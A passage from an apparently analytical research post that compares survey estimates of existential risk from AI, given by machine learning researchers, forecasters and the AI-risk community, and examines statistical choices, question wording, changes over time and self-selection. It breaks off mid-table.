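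The right choice for a pooled forecast is less clear. The ordinary mean makes sense if one respondent has the right probability but nobody can tell which, since each answer then deserves equal weight. It also suits calculations of expected deaths, which rise in proportion to the probability. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if the respondents are all competent and most of the spread comes from errors in judging orders of magnitude. Neither method corrects poor forecasting, and Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI, not in prediction.

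The same choice arises with forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tried combining individual forecasts with the median instead of the mean. This changed the result substantially, but the paper reports very low confidence that it was an improvement. Others can test their own choices because the code is open, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

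The choice of statistic can change the size of the gap between groups. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put ESPAI's direct extinction question to people attending a Harvard talk about the danger of AI, adding the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. Before the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience's median was about ten times that of the 2023 researchers, and its mean was about three times theirs.

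Choosing the median or the mean can change which group's estimates look higher. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the same ESPAI question. Their median was 10%, twice the researchers' median. But the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, so their mean was almost certainly below the researchers' 16.2%. A large minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised the researchers' mean, and the models had no equivalent group.

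## Matching the questions and measuring the gap on AI

The 30% median in Bensinger's survey is the estimated probability that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Grace and colleagues asked instead about extinction or similar disempowerment, in three versions. In the general version, the cause was future AI advances. In the loss-of-control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added a deadline to the general one. The table also includes ESPAI's long-run question, which covers five possible outcomes of HLMI.

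| Question | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Assumes advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | None | No |
| ESPAI, general | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | No |
| ESPAI, loss of control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | No |
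| ESPAI, 100-year | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | 100 years | No |
| ESPAI, long-run | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Overall impact of HLMI | None | Yes |

### What each mismatch does to the answers

Bensinger's outcome is the broadest. A future in which people live well but miss most of what they could have achieved might count as "drastically less", even though nobody in it is extinct or powerless. One respondent who answered 20% wrote that the phrase could describe either a great future that falls short of a better one or a destroyed world, and chose a number in between. Another, who answered 50%, had counted futures in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. The wording of ESPAI's outcome is also ambiguous. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction,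 and that some respondents wrote in about other disasters.

Estimates can vary greatly depending on the outcome being forecast. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by that date and 0.38% for extinction from AI. The first figure is almost six times the second, about the same ratio as between Bensinger's median of 30% and ESPAI's of 5%.

Bensinger's question specifies a narrower cause than ESPAI's general version does. If a dictator used obedient AI to seize power forever, that future would count under the general version but not under Bensinger's question, because the systems would be doing what their deployer wanted. If respondents read the questions literally, this difference should make the answers to Bensinger's lower. ESPAI's loss-of-control version is the closest match to his question.

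People don't always give narrower causes lower probabilities, though. Any extinction that results from losing control of AI also results from AI advances, so the loss-of-control version should have produced lower answers than the general one. In 2023, however, the mean was 19.4% for the loss-of-control version and 16.2% for the general one. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 means differed in the same direction. Respondents seem to find a disaster more probable when the question describes how it could happen. Bensinger's question also does this, which may have raised his results.

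The deadline seems to matter less. The 100-year version had a mean of 14.4%, less than two percentage points below the general version's, and the same median. Machine learning researchers who expect a disaster apparently expect most of the danger within a century, so the lack of a deadline in Bensinger's question probably explains little of the gap.

The long-run question assumes that someone will build advanced AI, while Bensinger's question and ESPAI's three direct ones do not. This assumption can change sceptics' estimates considerably. When the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. The assumption makes less difference to people who already expect such AI. One of Bensinger's respondents gave only 2%, but put the chance of humans building artificial general intelligence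 (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) at about 94%. Another gave 50%, but had included futures that disappoint because nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. On the most plausible narrow reading of the question, that respondent would have answered about 15%.

Some of these mismatches should raise Bensinger's figures and others should lower them. No survey had the same people answer both questions, so there is no reliable factor for converting answers to one into answers to the other.

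### The size of the gap

The table compares Bensinger's results with those of the 2023 ESPAI in several ways. It includes the odds ratio because a ratio of probabilities depends on whether the analyst counts disaster or its avoidance. A 30% chance of disaster is six times a 5% chance, but the corresponding chances of avoiding disaster, 70% and 95%, differ by a factor of only 1.4. The odds differ by a factor of 8.1 in both cases.

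| Comparison | Bensinger | ESPAI | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, general version | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Medians, loss of control | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Means, general version | 40% | 16.2% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Means, loss of control | 40% | 19.4% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Means, long-run question | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | 6.7 |

The same two surveys support either a twofold or a sixfold gap. The sixfold figure combines the most clustered statistic with a less suitable question. The loss-of-control version is the closest match, so threefold for the medians and twofold for the means are better estimates. The gap varies less in percentage points, staying between about 20 and 25 in the first four rows.

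The choice of ESPAI year makes little difference to the results on the direct questions. The 2022 survey, which was closer in time to Bensinger's, had the same medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, although only 149 and 162 people answered those versions. Using a different survey of the field changes the comparison more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that put the five-outcome question to authors at two of the same conferences. Its 524 participants gave a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome, one-fifteenth of Bensinger's median.

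Bensinger's survey and ESPAI found similar shares of respondents giving roughly 10% or more, but this is weak evidence that the gap is small, because the cutoffs and the questions differ. Bensinger also asked about a drastically worse future resulting from too little technical safety research, for which the median was 20%. Among the 19 safety and strategy researchers at five named organisations, 11 (58%) gave this more than 10%. In ESPAI, 51% gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control version. The first share excludes people who answered exactly 10%, one of the most popular answers, and the second includes them.

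Bensinger's result depends partly on where his respondents worked. The five who named MIRI as their employer had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. Without them and the 17 who named no identifiable affiliation, the median was 26% and the mean about 28%, which is only 1.4 times ESPAI's mean for loss of control. MIRI's researchers belong to the risk-focused community, so they should be included, but five people shouldn't have this much influence on an estimate for the whole community.

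### Other surveys of the risk-focused community

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety and governance shortly before Bensinger did. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports a median estimate of about 10% for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a 2023 project that brought together 11 experts "concerned" about AI and 11 sceptics. The most recent figures are in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk who agreed to share their answers.

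| Survey | People | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 75 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned group, 2023 | 11 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse due to AI by 2100 | 25%, later 20% | not given |
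| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's question should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's because it included deliberate misuse of AI and catastrophes in which AI was only a contributing factor. But its median was a third of Bensinger's. That median equals the machine learning researchers' median for loss of control and is twice their median for the general version. The mean, 23%, is 1.4 times ESPAI's 16.2%. The mean for a catastrophe within 50 years, 12%, is slightly lower than the 14.4% that machine learning researchers gave for 100 years, though the difference in deadlines could account for that.

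Two surveys of the same community therefore differ about as much as Bensinger's survey and ESPAI do on their best-matched question. One likely reason is that a larger share of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI. Among those who named an employer, 5 of 27 did, compared with 1 of 43 in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey, which also went to more of the smaller institutes. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett supplied a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents could have taken this as a hint that low answers were normal. Both samples were small, so random variation may have contributed too.

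The 2026 question comes closest to ESPAI's 100-year version in its outcome and deadline. The attendees' median was five times the machine learning researchers', and their mean was 2.4 times as high (6.3 and 3.1 times in odds). The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, equal to ESPAI's median. But the 2026 question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover pandemics, nuclear war and any other cause. In Ord's table, AI accounts for roughly three fifths of the total risk. If the same were true of these answers, the median for AI alone would be about 15%, or three times ESPAI's. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved quickly in between.

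The organisers say the attendees were a self-selected group who had probably already concluded that these risks deserved attention. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and another listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning as separate schools of thought. Better coverage of these schools could move the median either way, because MIRI's researchers tend to be more pessimistic and academics less so.

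Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opposing views, so the difference between the two groups can't be used to estimate the gap between the risk-focused community and a broad field. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times as high at the start and about 170 times as high at the end.

The project is more useful for showing how the same people's estimates change with the question. It defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. For this wider set, the median estimates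 were 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

Much of this disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 (medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). Most of their disagreement would therefore have remained if the question had assumed that AI would reach this level.

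### The same question for everyone

In the XPT, experts of every kind estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 4.75% for the 15 general existential-risk experts, 3% for the AI experts, and 2% for the nuclear and biological specialists. The general existential-risk experts' median is 1.6 times the AI experts' and 2.4 times the nuclear and biological specialists'. The ratios of the odds are almost the same, because all the probabilities are small.

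This gap is smaller partly because everyone answered the same question, and because that question counted only outcomes in which at most a few thousand people survive. Members of the risk-focused community may differ from others more over disempowerment than over extinction. One summit attendee in 2026 put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the XPT's question excluded.

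The groups were probably also more alike than those in the other comparisons. Many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, so some of the AI experts may have belonged to the risk-focused community. All the participants also had the same briefing material, which listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. People who are unsure of their own number may stay close to one they have just read. Months of discussion could also have brought the groups' estimates closer, but the participants persuaded one another very little, so this explanation is weaker.

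The small number of participants is another reason for caution. The 95% confidence intervals for the medians overlap widely, at 1.9% to 14% for the general experts, 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 1% to 4.03% for the other specialists. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and the groups are independent, the ratio of the general experts' median to the AI experts' could be anything from about a quarter to about ten. That range includes both a sixfold gap and no gap. The XPT is a better design than a comparison of unrelated surveys, but it had too few participants to show that the gap is small.

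### How the form of the question changes the answer

In 2023, the mean answer for "extremely bad" on ESPAI's long-run question was 9%, much lower than the 16.2% for the general version, although nearly everyone who answered one of the direct questions had also answered the long-run one. The long-run answers should have been higher, because that question assumes that HLMI exists and because "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the means for the other outcomes as 23% for extremely good, 29% for on balance good, 21% for neutral and 18% for on balance bad.

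When the answers have to total 100%, each point given to extinction must come from another outcome, whereas someone asked only about extinction can write down 20% without considering what else might happen. This probably explains some of the difference, but the effect varies, and in 2022 the two means were close, at 14% and 15.7%. Since Bensinger asked for a single probability, ESPAI's direct questions are a fairer comparison than its long-run question.

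Some researchers don't ask respondents for probabilities. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on language technology, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. An analyst can't convert this into a median probability, because someone who gives the event a 1% chance and someone who gives it 50% might both call it plausible.

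The largest effect of question format appeared in a survey of college graduates that the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. Graduates who were asked for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage gave a median of 5%. The organisers gave other graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

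Critics have used this result to argue that a machine learning researcher who writes 5% may believe the chance is tiny. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a minuscule number. AI Impacts adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. If seeing other unlikely events made people reduce their estimates so drastically, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give very low ones, but their answers are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

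These are good replies to the idea that respondents rounded a tiny number up to 5%. They are less convincing if many people have no number in mind until they see the question, because then neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is what they "really" think. Training in mathematics may make machine learning researchers less sensitive to wording, but it still affects their answers. ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task (HLMI) by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116.

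None of these surveys tested the "1 in X" format on both machine learning researchers and the risk-focused community. If the format lowered both groups' odds by the same factor, the odds ratio between them would stay the same. People who have already stated their estimates in public would probably change them less, which would widen the gap.

### Objections to ESPAI's questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism from two researchers whom Grace's team had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. In his view, almost any answer to such a question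 could support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer funded, careful assessments of each risk to a poll in which nobody has to justify a number.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. He also thought such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them.

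Dietterich's objection about assuming HLMI is relevant to the long-run question, but it can't explain the headline result, because the direct versions contain no such assumption and their medians were 5% or 10%. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because asking about extinction suggests that it is worth estimating. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction, but this doesn't show how they would have answered without the prompt.

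Van Erven is right that two researchers who both answer 5% may have different events in mind. But adding a mechanism would not necessarily lower the answers, because the loss-of-control version had the higher mean. Both criticisms also apply to Bensinger's question, which has no deadline and an even vaguer outcome. If leading questions raise everyone's estimates, they affect both groups' answers more than the gap between them.

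### An open question instead of a probability

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked authors of AI papers on a preprint server a question that did not suggest any particular danger: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the unpaid survey in June and July 2024 and analysed responses from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered this question. They sorted the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

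| Greatest worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. One respondent in the malicious use category wrote that the problem was not a superintelligence gone rogue but people exploiting much more "stupid" AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that ESPAI treats researchers as experts who can predict the future and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

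Their result is compatible with ESPAI's, because people can worry most about one risk and still think a catastrophe of another kind is likely enough to guard against. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, while a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern. In the London survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, a view that someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could also hold.

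The 3% is therefore the share who put existential risk first, and the share who worry about it at all must be at least as large. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, has the answer "Our survey suggests not" in its headline. That goes too far, because a question about researchers' greatest worry can't show how they feel about their second or third.

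The low response rate is another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4.3% of the people invited. Still, the open question is better evidence than ESPAI of what researchers think of when nobody has mentioned extinction.

The same question would probably show a much larger gap between the groups than any of the probabilities do, since most people in the risk-focused community chose their work because they consider existential risk important. The result would also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. In the 2026 summit survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. O'Donovan's team might have classified that concern as malicious use or concentration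 of power instead of existential risk.

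## How machine learning researchers' estimates moved after 2022

The gaps measured so far each come from a single point in time. AI has improved quickly since most of those surveys, and machine learning researchers' estimates may have moved closer to those of the risk-focused community as a result. ESPAI is the best record of their views over time, because AI Impacts has kept nearly all its questions the same since 2016. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their risk estimates hardly changed.

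### Dates and risks since 2016

The figures in the table come from Grace and colleagues. "Full automation" means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes are from the long-run question.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
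| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

To find the dates, the team asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. Each date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

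The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, which means progress was about as fast as researchers expected. Progress in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, which included the launch of ChatGPT, evidently surprised them, and their forecast for HLMI went from 38 years away to 24. Their forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

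The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which about 20% of the 2,652 authors invited took part, found a median risk estimate of 2%. Adding this to the ESPAI medians gives a series of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. The dip in 2019 may not reflect a real change in worry, because a different team ran that survey and the median of answers that cluster on round numbers can jump when few people change their minds. The 2019 median for an extremely good outcome was 20%, the same as in 2016, so the fall in optimism probably came between 2019 and 2022.

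Machine learning researchers had already moved somewhat closer to the risk-focused community's views before ChatGPT existed. They had become less hopeful about the best outcomes and much more likely to want safety research given higher priority, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5%.

### Could the changes be artefacts?

The 2022 survey covered authors at two venues, and the 2023 survey covered authors at six. If authors at the four new venues had expected HLMI much sooner, the forecast date would have moved without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with the rest. The two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation. The new venues can therefore account for roughly a month of the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast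 and two or three years of the 48-year shift in the full automation forecast.

The wording of the time questions had a larger effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first format put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the whole shift between the surveys, so comparing one format in 2022 with the other in 2023 could create a false trend or hide a real one.

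ESPAI avoids this problem by randomly assigning equal numbers of respondents to each format. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Among people who received the first format, the average date, excluding the most extreme answers, moved about 12.5 years earlier (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

A change in where respondents came from can't explain the whole 13-year shift either. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the difference between those groups would account for only 11 years. The shift in dates is real, at least among the kind of people who answer the surveys.

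The fall in the mean risk from 14% to 9% is more doubtful, because the means for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment changed little. They went from 15.7% to 16.2% in the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% in the loss-of-control version. The 2022 means come from only 149 and 162 people, respectively. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, the true change in the general version could be anything from a fall of nearly four points to a rise of nearly five, which is far short of a doubling.

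Part of the fall on the long-run question may come from people who didn't finish the 2022 survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 never answered this question. If all 179 would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%, so drop-out could explain at most about two thirds of the fall. Respondents in 2023 also gave slightly less probability to extreme outcomes, both good and bad, and therefore more to moderate ones, since the answers had to total 100%. Together with the answers to the direct questions, this looks more like a change in how people divided their 100% than a loss of concern about extinction.

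### Why earlier dates need not raise the risk

Most of ESPAI's risk questions don't depend on when HLMI arrives. Respondents answer the long-run question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, and two of the three direct questions have no deadline. An earlier arrival shouldn't change these risk estimates unless respondents think that faster development makes HLMI more dangerous. Only the 100-year version has a deadline, and AI Impacts first asked it in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Both forecast arrival dates, 2047 and 2060, are also well within a hundred years.

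An earlier date for HLMI should still raise the estimates of anyone who thinks that safety research needs time. That effect may have been too small to detect, or something else may have offset it. For example, a researcher who tried ChatGPT in 2023 could have concluded that HLMI was closer but also that AI systems were easier to instruct than expected. Views about what would happen after HLMI also stayed much the same. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave an "even chance" that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

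Many respondents may choose a number without working it out from anything. Someone who writes 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it" has no reason to change that number in a later survey. In that case, the steady median is weak evidence that the field considered the new systems and found them no more dangerous. It is still evidence against the idea that publicity drives the answers, because two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely reported in 2023, and neither the medians nor the means rose noticeably.

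### Following the same people

ESPAI draws new respondents each time, so a shift in its estimates could mean that opinions changed or only that different people answered. Surveying the same people twice would help distinguish the two.

Surveying the same people in each wave also reduces random error. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of σ and *n* people reply in each wave. If each wave samples new people, the change in the mean has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). If the same people reply both times, the standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If ρ is 0.8, this error is less than half as large, and a survey that sampled new people would need five times as many in each wave to match it.

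LEAP follows the same people over time, and in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it for the first time repeated a question from its first wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. Panel members gave the probability that AI would reach each level of a scale of technological impact by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

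Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did, which is visible only because the same people answered twice. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, and most of these changes cancelled out.

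However, a panel's views can diverge from those of its field. More than 75 of LEAP's 339 experts are missing from the matched comparison, and those who remain think about AI forecasts every month, unlike most of their colleagues. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good or bad. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

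The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which it defined in terms of non-physical work only. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% nearer 2057. This doesn't mean that ESPAI's shift towards earlier dates has reversed, because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, and they were predicting how the panel would vote as well as how the technology would develop.

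The risk-focused community's dates seem to have moved too. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, with a median of 2040 for AI that transforms the world. That was 20 years before the 2022 ESPAI's date for HLMI. The median date for AGI among the 2026 summit attendees was 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' 2050. The definitions differ too much for the change from 20 to 17 years to be meaningful, but the figures don't suggest that the gap has closed.

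### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. It used nearly the same threshold as the XPT, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, with AI as the direct cause. Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

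| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' median figures, with no scenario specified, were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A rough figure for 2100 depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in LEAP's first wave the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, though the question asked panel members to predict how the panel would later vote, which isn't quite the same as a probability. If rapid progress has a weight of 23%, and everything short of it is as dangerous as slow progress, the figure for 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 4%. Medians need not combine like this, but the same calculation gives 0.3% for 2030 and 1.9% for 2050, very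 close to the experts' figures.

A risk of about 4% is similar to the 5% median for ESPAI's 100-year version in 2023, and far below the 25% the summit attendees gave. Neither comparison is exact, because LEAP's definition leaves out a future in which AI takes control without killing many people, and the summit attendees counted every cause of disaster. LEAP's experts thought AI would account for about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

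These forecasts also help to explain why ESPAI's dates could move so far without a similar change in its risk estimates. LEAP's experts believe that speed matters, since their estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. But someone who shifts ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2100 by only 0.8 points. People who answer in steps of five points would probably give the same number as before.

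The ninth wave's medians cover all the experts, so they may not represent machine learning researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents, of whom 63 were computer scientists. If the mix in 2026 was similar, computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts. Academics and industry researchers in ESPAI both had a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, but ESPAI has no economists or think-tank staff for comparison. LEAP had not asked about catastrophe in this form before, so its answers are a baseline for measuring later change.

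### A lower bar for "catastrophic"

In 2026, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported much higher estimates from a Delphi study of 272 experts, carried out late in 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, affordable measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

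The thirtyfold difference between this figure and LEAP's 0.3% doesn't show that experts' estimates rose, because the two studies used different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage (which a single severe hurricane can do), or caused an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold for deaths was more than 800 times higher, at 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people.

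LEAP's estimates depend heavily on how severe an event the question describes. In the ninth wave, LEAP also asked its experts about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, roughly fifty times the panel's estimate for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030.

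Even so, the MIT experts seem more worried than LEAP's. Their 10% applies to each of 18 risks separately. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. They overlap a good deal, but the combined chance must still be at least as high as that of the most likely single risk. However, the MIT figures are means, while LEAP's are medians. The MIT study's participants also included staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks for large companies, so they are not a sample of the machine learning field.

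### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but its blog lists none, so the published series still ends in October 2023. A newer survey would probably have found earlier dates. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and LEAP's experts were still underestimating progress on a hard programming test in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* explains that LEAP's tenth wave is about benefits such as longer lives, so it doesn't extend the record on risk.

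One sign of a larger change in opinion is a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. If the two surveys reached similar researchers, the field has probably moved towards the risk-focused community on policy. Its estimates of the probability of catastrophe may not have changed, since a researcher who has given extinction a 5% chance since 2016 could decide in 2026 that a 5% risk is unacceptable.

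## How much self-selection would produce the gap

Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% and ESPAI's gave 5% on the general question, a difference of 2.1 in log-odds. Selection probably accounts for some of that difference, and a small model shows how much selection would account for all of it. The model ignores the mismatch between the two questions, though that mismatch probably explains part of the gap.

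### A model of the field

Suppose that machine learning researchers' log-odds follow a normal distribution, which is defined by its centre and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions spread. The median of 5% puts the centre at ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. To match ESPAI's mean of 16.2%, the standard deviation must be about 2.4, which gives a mean of 16.1%.

This curve fits the real answers fairly well. In the model, the middle half of the field lies between 1% and 21%, a span of 20 points, compared with 19 points in ESPAI. The model puts 11% of researchers at 50% or higher, while AI Impacts counted 9% in 2022, though on the long-run question. The fit is worse at round numbers. About 38% of the model's researchers give at least 10%, compared with 47% in the survey, where many people wrote exactly 10%. The model also has nobody at exactly zero.

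### Joining only above a threshold

Now suppose that people join the risk-focused community only if their estimate is above some threshold, that everyone above it is equally likely to join, and that joining doesn't change anyone's estimate.

| Part of the field that might join | Lowest estimate in the community | Community's median |
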